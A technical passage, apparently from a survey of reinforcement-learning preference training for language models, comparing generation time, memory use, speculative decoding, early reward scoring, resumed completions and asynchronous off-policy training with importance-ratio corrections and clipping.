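Generation tends to take a larger share of step time when responses are longer. The cleanest evidence comes from Gholipour and colleagues, who compared two runs that differed only in response length. In the first, the policy generated responses with lengths taken from records of real requests to a Microsoft Azure service in October 2024. In the second, those lengths were scaled up. Both runs used GRPO on 16 Huawei Ascend processors, and the figures are averages over the first 60 steps. Gholipour and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the share was about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. They attribute their own lower figures to the shorter responses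 in production traffic.

Xu, Xue and colleagues put generation at 60% to 80% of training time, and they measured the last few completions taking 30% to 80% of generation time. If both ranges hold, those eight completions out of 256 could account for 18% to 64% of all training time.

However, generation can take up a large share of a step because the other phases are short. Chang and colleagues measured almost identical generation times for PPO and GRPO, at 31.5 and 31.8 seconds per step. The remaining phases took 16.0 seconds with PPO and 11.1 with GRPO, so generation accounted for 66% of the PPO step and 74% of the shorter GRPO step. The most likely cause of the difference is PPO's extra network, the value model.

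Most of these measurements come from maths and code, where a program can check the answer. Few published timings cover the case that matters most for preference training, where a learned reward model scores answers of ordinary chat length. The closest is Wang and colleagues' figure of "more than 68.4%", but they do not say which reward model they used or how they set up the run.

Their later experiments allow a rough check. With prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and a limit of 2,048 tokens, their system generated text 2.10 times as fast on average as the standard system they built it on, and the whole training process became 1.47 times as fast. Solving the formula above for $g$ gives a share of about 61%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the speed-ups were 2.17 and 1.42, which imply about 55%. Both results are somewhat below the headline figure, though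 they are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, generation takes 60% of a PPO step for a chat model with 70 billion weights, 128 prompts and at most 512 tokens per response. This figure comes from a worked example, and the guide reports no measurement to support it. Together with the 49% for production-length responses, it suggests that generation takes between half and two thirds of a typical preference-training step. Doubling generation speed would then make training about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the figures from long reasoning runs suggest.

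Total running times show that on-policy training is slow, even without a breakdown by phase. Yan and colleagues used PPO with a learned reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With TRL, a widely used training library, the run took 4,300 minutes, or about three days, on eight H200 GPUs. It reached its plateau at around step 600, which implies roughly seven minutes per step for a batch of 112 prompts. The memory floor for a completion of 1,024 tokens is only a few seconds, so the choice of software probably accounts for much of the time.

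### The memory that extra models take

Preference training also has to fit several models in memory, and PPO with a learned reward needs four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *ReaL* describes six jobs for them in each step. The policy generates completions, the other three models each process the finished text, and the trainer updates the policy and the value model.

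Suppose all four models have 8 billion weights. The reference and reward models only make forward passes, so they need 16 GB of memory each. Each model in training commonly needs 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB, because the trainer also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights, and running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each weight update.

| Method | Models in training | Models that only make forward passes | Memory |
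|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | policy | reference | 144 GB |
| Online DPO, RLOO or GRPO with a learned reward | policy | reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO with a learned reward | policy, value | reference, reward | 288 GB |

These totals leave out the KV caches, the intermediate results the trainer keeps for the backward pass, and the inference engine's 16 GB copy of the policy. For PPO, the models alone would fill more than three and a half H100s.

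Memory use also affects speed. The models take up space that caches could use, so the engine decodes fewer completions at once and gets fewer tokens from each read of the weights. Wang and colleagues found that memory limits also slowed updates in OpenRLHF, an open-source training system. It had to keep several sets of weights in GPU memory throughout the step, so it processed smaller batches during the update to avoid running out, which made that phase considerably longer. Other systems move idle models to the computer's main memory, but bringing them back takes time.

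Another solution is to give a model its own hardware. Yan and colleagues reserved one of their eight GPUs for the reward model and used the other seven for generation and training. In an ordinary synchronous step, the reward model's GPU is idle until the policy has generated some completions to score, and idle again during the update.

GRPO and RLOO save 128 GB of memory in this example, but they need several completions per prompt. He and colleagues report that they usually use 16 in their production runs. The developer therefore has to generate more text unless they reduce the number of prompts in each batch.

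Timings from reasoning training tend to overstate the share of a preference-training step spent on generation, because reasoning responses are longer. They also tend to leave out the memory and time needed for a learned reward model, which can be as large as the policy, because maths answers can be checked by a program that needs almost no GPU memory.

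## Making generation faster while the policy stays current

Developers can make the generation phase much shorter before they resort to training on old completions. Some methods leave the training data unchanged. Others include a little text from older versions of the policy, or change which completions the trainer receives, even though training still alternates between generation and updates.

### Dedicated inference engines

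Training libraries can generate text, but slowly. In a 2024 comparison using a model with 7 billion weights, the inference engine vLLM was 12 times as fast as Transformers, a general-purpose library from Hugging Face. Much of an engine's advantage comes from fitting more completions into each batch. A simple generator reserves cache memory for the longest completion it allows. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B would need 0.27 GB per completion, though a chat response of median length (378 tokens) fills only 0.05 GB. vLLM allocates cache memory in small blocks as each completion grows, so it can fit about five times as many responses of that length. It also starts a new completion as soon as another ends.

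In the illustrative 100-second step, generating 12 times as fast would leave 45 seconds, 40 of them spent on other phases.

Keeping the engine's copy of the weights current takes extra work. The trainer usually stores the weights at higher precision and splits them across GPUs differently, so it has to gather them, convert them to the engine's format, split them again and send them. Over a 50 GB/s link, sending alone takes about a third of a second for a small model with 16 GB of weights, but would take 16 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights. Gholipour and colleagues describe a system, AReaL-DTE, that sends only the weights that changed, which made the transfer about seven times as fast. Fewer than 2% change in a typical step, presumably because most updates are too small to alter a weight's 16-bit value.

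If the trainer and the engine share GPUs, the engine also has to free its cache memory before each update and reclaim it afterwards. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that releases the physical memory but keeps the addresses reserved. The engine's prepared sequences of GPU operations refer to those addresses, so they don't need to be rebuilt after each update.

vLLM and its competitors were built for chat services, where each user wants a quick reply. They keep each completion on the GPU where it started, so they can't spread the last few long ones over idle hardware. Xu, Xue and colleagues estimate that this kind of imbalance costs existing engines 10% to 70% of achievable performance on large batches. BatchGen can pause a completion, move it to another GPU or split its computation across several. On 128 GPUs it finished batches up to 2.3 times as fast. Part of that gain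 is specific to models that send each token through a small subset of their weights, because BatchGen also groups tokens that need the same subset.

### Speculative decoding

Ordinary decoding reads all the weights to produce one token per completion. Speculative decoding tries to get several tokens from each read:

1. A cheap source, such as a small model, drafts the next few tokens.
2. The policy processes the whole draft in one forward pass, which yields its own probabilities at every position.
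3. The engine checks the drafted tokens from left to right. It keeps them until one fails the test, replaces that token and discards the rest. If every token passes, it samples one more from the probabilities that the pass has already produced.

The test in step 3 can leave the policy's distribution unchanged. At a given position, let $p(t)$ be the policy's probability for token $t$ and $q(t)$ the drafter's. The engine accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(t)/q(t))$. After a rejection, it samples a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(t) - q(t))$. The overall chance of rejection is

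$$R = 1 - \sum_u \min\big(p(u), q(u)\big) = \sum_u \max\big(0, p(u) - q(u)\big),$$

which is also the number that makes the replacement probabilities sum to one. The chance that the engine outputs $t$ is therefore

$$q(t)\min\!\Big(1, \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\Big) + R \cdot \frac{\max\big(0, p(t) - q(t)\big)}{R} = p(t).$$

Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes A 80% of the time, and the engine accepts three quarters of those proposals, so A comes out 60% of the time. The engine replaces the rejected A's with B, which adds 20% to the 20% of cases where the drafter proposed B, so B comes out 40% of the time.

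A poor drafter wastes time but does not bias the completions. A looser acceptance test would keep more of each draft, but the completions would no longer come from the current policy alone.

If each drafted token passes with probability $a$, independently of the others, a draft of $k$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

tokens per pass. With four drafted tokens, that is 3.4 at $a = 0.8$ and 1.9 at $a = 0.5$.

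Processing the extra tokens adds almost no time while the GPU is waiting for memory, but a large batch uses up the spare computing capacity. For 64 completions with five tokens each, the arithmetic would take an H100 about 5 ms at peak speed, close to the 7.3 ms needed for the memory reads. Speculative decoding therefore helps most near the end of a batch, when only a few long completions remain.

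### Drafting from earlier completions

Training often returns to the same prompts, and a policy's new answer to a prompt tends to share many phrases with its earlier ones. Chang and colleagues' system, SRT, uses those earlier answers as drafts, so it needs no drafting model.

For each prompt, SRT stores the token sequences from earlier completions in a tree, along with how often each token followed a given sequence. During generation, it finds the longest stretch of recent text that also occurs in the tree. It then drafts the most frequent continuations, and the policy checks them. If nothing matches, the engine decodes one token normally and tries again. The tree uses ordinary computer memory, leaving GPU memory free.

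The engine keeps drafted tokens only up to the first mismatch with the policy's own choices. Chang and colleagues state that this preserves the on-policy distribution but give no proof. The argument for exact speculative decoding applies here too, provided the engine samples the policy's choices from the policy's probabilities.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on maths problems with PPO, GRPO, DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and ReTool, in which the model uses tools over several turns. Times are in seconds per step.

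| Method | Generation, standard | Generation, SRT | Whole step, standard | Whole step, SRT | Step speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.5 | 15.2 | 47.5 | 31.5 | 1.51 |
| GRPO | 31.8 | 15.4 | 42.9 | 26.2 | 1.64 |
| DAPO | 44.1 | 31.5 | 81.7 | 68.7 | 1.19 |
| ReTool | 49.0 | 28.7 | 74.8 | 58.3 | 1.28 |

In the best case, generation is about twice as fast, which makes training roughly 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Some other drafting methods did worse. A simple method based on repeated phrases barely changed the times for PPO and GRPO. SuffixDecoding, an earlier method designed for ordinary text generation, helped with PPO but made DAPO's generation phase 42% longer.

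SRT needs text in its tree before it can draft, which is a problem in runs that use each prompt only once. When a method samples several completions per prompt, the early tokens of one completion can serve as drafts for the others. SRT can also use idle GPUs to generate text for upcoming prompts. That text goes into the tree but is never used for training, because an older policy generated it. The timings above exclude this feature, which Chang and colleagues tested only in simulation.

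All of these runs used maths problems, where answers to the same problem probably overlap more than answers to an open-ended request. But Wang and colleagues' results with RLHFSpec show that speculative decoding can also work for chat. Gholipour and colleagues also cite DAS, a system that drafts from past completions and had identical training curves with and without speculation.

### Scoring while the policy generates

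OPPO, by Yan and colleagues, runs the reward model during generation by sending it each completion in chunks. While the policy generates one chunk, the reward model processes the previous one and stores the intermediate results. When the completion ends, the reward model only has to process the last chunk before giving a score.

The score still depends on the whole completion, so the update is the same as in ordinary PPO, and chunk size affects only the speed. In tests, chunks of about 500 tokens worked best. With 100-token chunks the GPUs spent too much time switching between models, and chunks of 1,000 tokens or more reduced the overlap.

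OPPO also avoids waiting for the slowest completions. If a batch needs $B$ completions, it starts $B + \Delta$ and updates the policy once $B$ have ended. It keeps the unfinished ones and continues them in the next step. The software adjusts $\Delta$ according to the recent trend in reward. (The paper's equation raises $\Delta$ while reward is improving, whereas its pseudocode lowers it.)

Yan and colleagues tested the two parts separately in their Stack Exchange runs. The table shows how many minutes each setup took to reach the same reward.

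| Setup | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, the standard library | 4,200 | 13,000 |
| Early scoring only | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Carrying over unfinished completions only | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 5,200 |

OPPO saves most of its time by not waiting for every completion to finish before each update. As a result, about 21% of completions arrive at least one update late, nearly all of these by exactly one, so OPPO is slightly off-policy. Early scoring saves less time and does not change the data.

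TRL is also a slow baseline. In a separate comparison, OPPO took 100 seconds per step, while synchronous versions of the training system veRL took 120 to 125 and the asynchronous system AReaL took 110. A developer who already uses veRL or AReaL should expect a speedup of 10% to 26%, far less than the 1.8 to 2.8 times reported against TRL.

### Resuming unfinished completions

APRIL applies the same idea to reasoning training on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Each update needed 256 completions, eight for each of 32 prompts. APRIL requested 512, stopped when enough had finished, and put the unfinished ones at the front of the queue for the next step.

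Generation throughput rose by 22.5% on average, with gains of 24% to 50% for GRPO but only 9% to 14% for DAPO. These figures cover only the generation phase, so the whole training step speeds up by less. If generation takes 55% of the step, as one estimate for chat suggests, a 22.5% gain makes training about 11% faster. This assumes that chat completions vary in length as much as maths completions do.

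A resumed completion comes from more than one policy. Suppose version $k$ of the policy writes the first $m$ tokens, the trainer updates the weights, and version $k+1$ writes the rest. The probability of the full completion is then

$$\pi_k(y_{1:m} \mid x)\;\pi_{k+1}(y_{m+1:n} \mid x,\, y_{1:m}),$$

where $y_{1:m}$ stands for the first $m$ tokens and $n$ is the total length. Neither version alone would produce completions with this probability. The new version might never have written that opening, yet it has to continue from it. The KV cache from the old weights is out of date as well, so an exact restart has to process the opening again.

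PPO and GRPO can correct for a completion that mixes tokens from older and newer versions of the policy if the generation engine records each token's probability when it generates the token. Another option is to leave the older tokens out of the loss. Online DPO can use the whole completion without a correction, since its loss does not depend on which model generated the text.

In APRIL's runs, about 40% of tokens were carried over from earlier steps, though no completion needed more than five successive versions of the policy. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, averaged 2.1 points higher than with standard training. Most of that gain came from two of the twelve comparisons, in which APRIL gained 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten averaged a gain of 0.4 points. The results suggest that this much staleness did no harm on maths, but they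 are weak evidence that it helps. None of the runs used a learned reward model.

Keeping the unfinished completions avoids biasing training toward short answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are short and average a score of 0.4, while the other half are long and average 0.8. If a trainer started 512 completions and discarded the slower half, the batch would average 0.4 instead of the policy's true average of 0.6, and the trainer would never reinforce the better answers. Difficult prompts would also tend to disappear from training, because their answers are longer.

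With APRIL, long completions still arrive, but later. Over a long run the mix of lengths is about right, although the longest completions are always the stalest. APRIL also waits until all eight completions for a prompt have finished before using any, so GRPO's group average isn't based only on the shorter ones. This adds only modest waiting because completions for the same prompt have similar lengths. With GRPO, the standard deviation of length was under 1,500 tokens within a prompt, compared with 4,000 to 4,500 across a batch.

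Some methods end unfinished completions permanently. Gholipour and colleagues describe ESPO, which stops a reasoning attempt when the policy's probabilities suggest that it has gone wrong, and counts it as a failure. ESPO saved more than 20% of tokens and reached 46.3% on AIME 2024. Stopping attempts at random at the same rate gave 42.4%, so the choice of which attempts to stop matters. ESPO's approach would be hard to apply to preference training because a learned reward model scores unfinished text unreliably.

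Sorting prompts by expected completion length also reduces the wait. Long completions then share a batch with other long ones, and no completion has to continue across a policy update. RollPacker does this, and its developers report that it makes training at least twice as fast. However, batches sorted by length are no longer random samples of the prompts, and may also be sorted by difficulty.

### Mismatched engines and low-precision generation

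Even a system that waits for every completion isn't exactly on-policy, because the inference engine and the training library assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The two programs order and group their calculations differently, which can change the last digits of a sum because computers round the result of each operation.

The differences can build up over a long completion. Suppose the two log probabilities differ by a random amount of about 0.01 at each token, independently of the other tokens. Over 1,000 tokens the typical total difference is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.32$, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole completion differ by a factor of about 1.4. Over 10,000 tokens the factor is about 2.7.

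A common correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{generate}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The trainer usually caps $w_t$ so that a few tokens cannot dominate. This requires the engine's own probabilities. Some trainers instead recompute the original probabilities with the training software. PPO's ratio then starts at exactly 1 and the mismatch becomes invisible, although it still affects the data. Exact speculative decoding doesn't help here, since it preserves the distribution of the inference engine, which is the one that differs from the trainer's.

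Low-precision generation is faster but widens the gap. Storing an 8-billion-weight model in 8 bits per weight instead of 16 halves its size to 8 GB and cuts the minimum time per token on an H100 from 4.8 ms to 2.4 ms. The gain is smaller in a full batch because each pass also reads the caches. With 64 completions of 1,024 tokens, the caches total 8.6 GB, so halving the size of the weights makes the pass at most 1.5 times as fast unless the caches shrink too. The system must also convert the weights again after every update.

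Rounding the weights to low precision makes the policy that generates the text differ from the one being trained. Gholipour and colleagues treat low-precision generation as an exception among hardware savings because it needs an explicit correction for this mismatch. They list systems that generate with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Of these, Jet-RL also trains in 8 bits, which reduces the mismatch, while AIS keeps the trainer at 16 bits and adjusts the strength of the correction for each batch.

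### Generating for fewer prompts

A developer can also save time by generating only for prompts that are likely to provide a useful training signal. In reasoning training, if a prompt's completions are all correct or all wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the generation is wasted. GRESO, another method in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, uses past results to predict and skip such prompts. It reduced the number of completions needed by a factor of 3.35 and made training twice as fast. GRESO's criterion for skipping prompts doesn't carry over directly to learned reward models, because they rarely give two completions exactly the same score.

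DOTA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, designed for online DPO, uses a different measure. For a pair with chosen completion $y_c$ and rejected completion $y_r$, it computes

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

A high value means that the policy assigns a higher probability to the worse completion than to the better one, so it can apparently still learn from the pair. Calculating the value takes almost no extra compute because the engine has already produced both probabilities.

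Computing the measure for every prompt would require generating completions for all of them, which DOTA is designed to avoid. It therefore sorts the prompts into clusters (125 for one dataset) and samples a few prompts from each. It then favours clusters with high average values, adding a bonus for those it has rarely sampled, and stops once it has used 30% of the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the completions with a learned reward model. The table gives total compute in units of $10^{18}$ operations, the average score on nine tests with definite answers, and the average score on four open-ended benchmarks graded by a judge model.

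| Prompts used for training | Computing | Definite answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Best 30%, selected after generating for all | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| 30% that DOTA selected before generating | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

DOTA matched training on the full set with less than a third of the computing. The random sample used about as much computing as DOTA but scored 3.5 to 4.7 points lower, so the choice of prompts accounts for the difference.

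The theory behind the measure is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues want pairs that produce large gradients, and they show that the size of a pair's DPO gradient depends mainly on the gradient of the expression above. They then use the expression's value instead, but a function's value does not determine its gradient. The measure also sums log probabilities over all tokens without correcting for length, so it will tend to favour pairs whose chosen completion is longer than the rejected one, which could encourage longer answers.

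DOTA refreshed its completions only three times per run, so its training was iterative rather than at $s = 1$. Zhang and colleagues counted operations instead of measuring time. Their figures imply that generation and scoring made up about a third of the operations when they used every prompt. The share of time was probably larger, because GPUs run far below peak speed during generation.

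## Training on completions from an earlier version of the model

The methods in the previous section shorten the trainer's wait for new completions but don't eliminate it. Training on completions from an earlier version of the policy avoids much of the remaining wait. Developers either generate a large batch and take several updates on it, or run generation and updates at the same time on separate hardware.

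### Several updates per batch

In phased generation, the engine produces enough completions for $N$ updates in one go. The trainer splits them into $N$ mini-batches, takes one update on each, and only then sends new weights to the engine. The synchronisation interval is therefore $s = N$, and the completions are up to $N - 1$ updates old.

The number of completions per update stays the same, so time is saved only on what happens once per batch, which is usually mostly the wait for a few long completions to finish. The illustrative 100-second step has 60 seconds of generation, 10 of scoring, 25 for the update and 5 for the transfer. Suppose the GPUs are busy for the first 30 seconds of generation and spend the other 30 waiting for long completions. Four on-policy steps take 400 seconds. With $N = 4$, generation takes 150 seconds (120 busy and 30 waiting), scoring and updates take 140, and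 the single transfer takes 5. The total is 295 seconds, or about 74 per update, which makes training 1.36 times as fast. The time per update cannot fall below 65 seconds, however large $N$ becomes.

A developer can also train on each completion more than once, as PPO often does. This reduces the number of completions to generate, but the model sees the same text repeatedly, and that text becomes more out of date with each update.

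### Generating and updating at the same time

An asynchronous system uses some GPUs for generation and the rest for training. Running both at once saves no time if the hardware was already fully busy.

Suppose all 40 GPUs work on each phase of the 100-second step in turn, and every phase speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs. Generation takes $60 \times 40 = 2{,}400$ GPU-seconds and the other phases take 1,600. An asynchronous system could assign 24 GPUs to generation and 16 to the other phases. Each group would take 100 seconds, so the system would still complete one update every 100 seconds.

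Training on completions from an earlier version of the model saves time because GPUs spend less of it idle. If they spend half of the generation phase waiting for the longest completions to finish, generation contains only 1,200 GPU-seconds of useful work. An asynchronous engine can start a new completion whenever another ends, which keeps its GPUs busy and reduces the total to 2,800 GPU-seconds, or 70 seconds per update. Systems that already reserve separate GPUs for generation and training save time in another way, by running both phases at once instead of leaving each group idle while the other works. This would cut the illustrative step from 100 seconds to about 65, even if every batch still waited for its longest completion.

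Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, express the straggler argument as a pair of bounds. Let $W$ be the time that all the generation and training work would take if it were spread evenly over the hardware, $L$ the time for the longest completion, and $\alpha$ the largest number of updates by which a completion may lag. Then

$$T_{\text{sync}} \le W + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le W + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}.$$

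Both bounds have the same work term, but the straggler term is smaller in the asynchronous bound. With $W = 70$ and $L = 30$, the bound is 100 seconds for synchronous training, 85 at $\alpha = 1$, 80 at $\alpha = 2$ and 70 if $\alpha$ has no limit, so $\alpha = 2$ gives two thirds of the possible saving. These are upper limits on the time, so they don't prove that every asynchronous run is faster, and the asynchronous bound assumes an ideal split of the hardware.

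The throughput gained by training on older completions depends on how the GPUs are split between training and generation. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with checkable answers, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per completion. With 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, $\alpha = 1$ raised throughput by 25% over synchronous training, and larger values gave no further gain. With 24 for training and 16 for generation, the gain was 28% at $\alpha = 1$ and 64% at $\alpha = 2$, with no improvement at larger values. Eight GPUs were probably too few to generate completions as fast as the trainer used them on average, and allowing staler completions cannot fix that.

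The paper's headline result is larger, at 2.24 times the throughput of synchronous training on 128 GPUs, but that comparison uses a simple synchronous system. A better synchronous system, which scheduled each completion separately, made up part of the difference while staying on-policy.

### One update behind, with a learned reward

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, applied this approach to preference training and knew of no earlier published work that had done so. While the engine generates a batch with version $t$ of the policy, the trainer updates version $t$ on the previous batch, which came from version $t - 1$. When both have finished, the trainer passes version $t + 1$ to the engine and the cycle repeats. Apart from the first batch, every completion is one update old when the trainer uses it, which is the shortest lag an asynchronous system allows.

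In their largest test, they trained a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 human-written answers from the No Robots dataset. GPT-4o then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with one another and with the human ones, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they ran online DPO on eight H100 GPUs, using one for generation and seven for training. The synchronous and asynchronous runs used the same hardware and software. With GPT-4o as the judge, both raised the model's win rate against human-written answers from 31.8% to 57.2%.

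They also trained Rho-1B, a small model, on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. Accuracy was 52.2% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous training.

The paper reports that the chatbot run was 38% faster and the GSM8K run 68% faster, but these percentages don't measure the same thing. In the main results, the chatbot's training time falls from 230 to 142, with no unit given, and 38% is the share of time saved. An appendix instead gives 213 and 154 minutes for what appear to be the same runs, and with those times 38% is the increase in throughput. The 68% for GSM8K is also an increase in throughput. The table gives each result as both time saved and increase in throughput.

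| Run | Reward | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO (main results) | learned | 230 | 142 | 38% | 1.62 |
| Chatbot, online DPO (appendix) | learned | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 1.38 |
| Chatbot, PPO | learned | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 1.14 |
| GSM8K, online DPO | checkable | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 1.69 |

The appendix figures for the chatbot look more reliable because they fit the measured step times. A synchronous step took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training, and an asynchronous step took 39 seconds. Over 233 steps, that comes to about 210 minutes for synchronous training and 151 for asynchronous.

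With perfect overlap, a step would last as long as its slower phase. The chatbot's step would have fallen from 54 seconds to 33, a speed-up of 1.64. In practice, running the two phases at the same time slowed both, so generation took 26 seconds and training took 39. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest this happened because Python lets only one thread execute at a time and because sending weights to the engine interrupts training.

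Overlapping two phases can at most double the speed, and only if they take equally long. On GSM8K they nearly did, with 12.2 seconds for generation and 12.8 for training, which helps to explain the larger gain there. PPO gained least, probably because its value model made training so slow that generation was a small part of the step.

These figures also depend on the baseline. A synchronous run that reserves one GPU for generation leaves the other seven idle while that GPU works, so an asynchronous run can remove a lot of idle time. Noukhovitch and colleagues concede that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably outperform their setup. In their earlier tests on summarisation, the asynchronous run with a 2.8-billion-weight policy was 25% faster, but it generated text with vLLM, while the synchronous run used a slow training library.

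In that summarisation run, training took twice as long as generation, so the generation GPU was idle half the time. The researchers used the spare time to generate four completions per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. The average reward gap between the two roughly doubled. With half the learning rate and half as many updates, the policy reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with synchronous training, though it moved further from its starting point. The one-step method was later added to open-instruct, a public training library whose developers used it for Tülu 3.

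### Online DPO tolerates more staleness than PPO or RLOO

To test lags longer than one update, Noukhovitch and colleagues used phased generation and varied $N$ from 1 to 64. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 6.7 billion weights served as the gold standard and relabelled a set of human comparisons. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on the new labels and used it to score completions from a policy with 410 million weights. Each run lasted 256 updates of 512 completions.

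With PPO, $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar win rates, but win rates fell as $N$ increased further, apparently because stale data slowed learning. RLOO also got worse. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. PPO did best when training was fully on-policy, so this experiment doesn't support choosing DPO if a developer can train with $s = 1$.

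Online DPO also compares two completions per prompt. To check whether the second completion explained the result, the researchers sampled two completions, kept the one with the higher reward, and trained the policy to imitate it. This method's performance fell when the completions came from an earlier version of the policy. Online DPO's advantage therefore seems to come from contrasting a better completion with a worse one in the loss. It may also help that the DPO loss is meaningful regardless of where the pair came from, whereas PPO and RLOO estimate how to improve the policy from a sample of its own output.

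Staleness hurt larger policies less. With 2.8 billion weights, even the run at $N = 64$ ended close to the best result, while the 410-million-weight policy was far from its best at $N = 16$. Making the reward model larger did not have this effect. The trend is encouraging for today's much larger models, but it was measured at only three sizes, all of them small. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable with a learned reward, even at 8 billion weights.

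### Correcting for old completions

PPO, GRPO and RLOO need a correction when the policy has changed since it generated the data. Suppose the old policy gave answers A and B equally often, so its batch contains equal numbers of each, but the current policy would give A 80% of the time and B 20%. The trainer multiplies each answer's contribution by its importance ratio, the current probability divided by the old one, which is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A then counts for 80% of the batch and B for 20%, as in fresh data.

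Noukhovitch and colleagues had to add this importance ratio and PPO's clipping to RLOO before including it in their comparison. A version with no such ratio in its gradient fell to a win rate of zero at $N = 16$.

For a completion of $T$ tokens, the ratio is a product of one factor per token:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}.$$

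Small changes compound because a completion's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token is 0.1% more likely than before, a completion of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 2.7, and one of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of about 22,000. In practice some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the changes partly cancel, but a few completions can still dominate the batch. PPO and GRPO therefore weight each token by its own $w_t$ instead of the product.

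Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out when that shortcut is justified. Write each factor as $1 + \delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small enough,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t,$$

and the token-by-token objective then pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as the exact one. With $\delta_t = 0.0001$ over 1,000 tokens, the two sides are 1.105 and 1.1. With $\delta_t = 0.001$ over 10,000 tokens, they are about 22,000 and 11. The correction that trainers actually use is thus sound only when the old and current policies are close, and long completions need them to be closer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove a matching limit on the error, which grows in proportion to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of $|\log w_t|$ over the completion.

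The engine mismatch described in the previous section adds to the gap. Zheng and colleagues split the full ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the inference engine computes it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training software computes it, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and earlier tokens. The first factor on the right is the engine mismatch, and the second is the effect of staleness.

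### How clipping limits the damage

Importance ratios make the data representative on average, but large ratios make each update noisy. Clipping limits them, and methods differ in how they treat a token whose ratio is outside the allowed band. For example, a token from a completion with above-average reward might have a ratio of 1.3 when the band is 0.8 to 1.2. In PPO and GRPO, that token contributes nothing to the gradient. CISPO, a later method, keeps the token but reduces its weight to 1.2. Truncated importance sampling caps only very large ratios, so with a cap of 5 the weight would stay at 1.3.

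When the data is stale, a token's probability ratio can fall outside PPO's clipping band before the trainer has made any updates on that token, and PPO may then discard it. Decoupled PPO solves this by using two older policies. It computes the importance weight from the policy that generated the token, but centres the clipping band on a more recent one. The band then limits how far the next updates can move the policy, however old the data is.

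Zheng and colleagues tested these safeguards on a model with 30 billion weights, using maths problems with checkable answers and 1,024 completions per update. They generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit, which makes the engine mismatch unusually large. On-policy training collapsed rapidly when they removed the correction for that mismatch. Training with two or four updates per batch also collapsed early when they left out clipping.

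It also collapsed without routing replay, a safeguard specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small subset of their weights, called experts. After an update, the model may send the same token to different experts, and the token's probability can then jump even if the weights have barely moved. Routing replay makes the trainer reuse an earlier routing. With two updates per batch, replaying the routing that the training software computes with the old weights worked best. With four or eight, replaying the inference engine's routing worked better. Both methods make the trainer optimise a slightly different model from the one that will generate the next batch. Replay brought no benefit in on-policy training.

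Clipping and importance ratios mattered less in a smaller and less extreme setting. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with GRPO and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. The standard method scored 49.1%, compared with 48.1% without clipping and 47.3% without importance ratios.

### Limits on staleness

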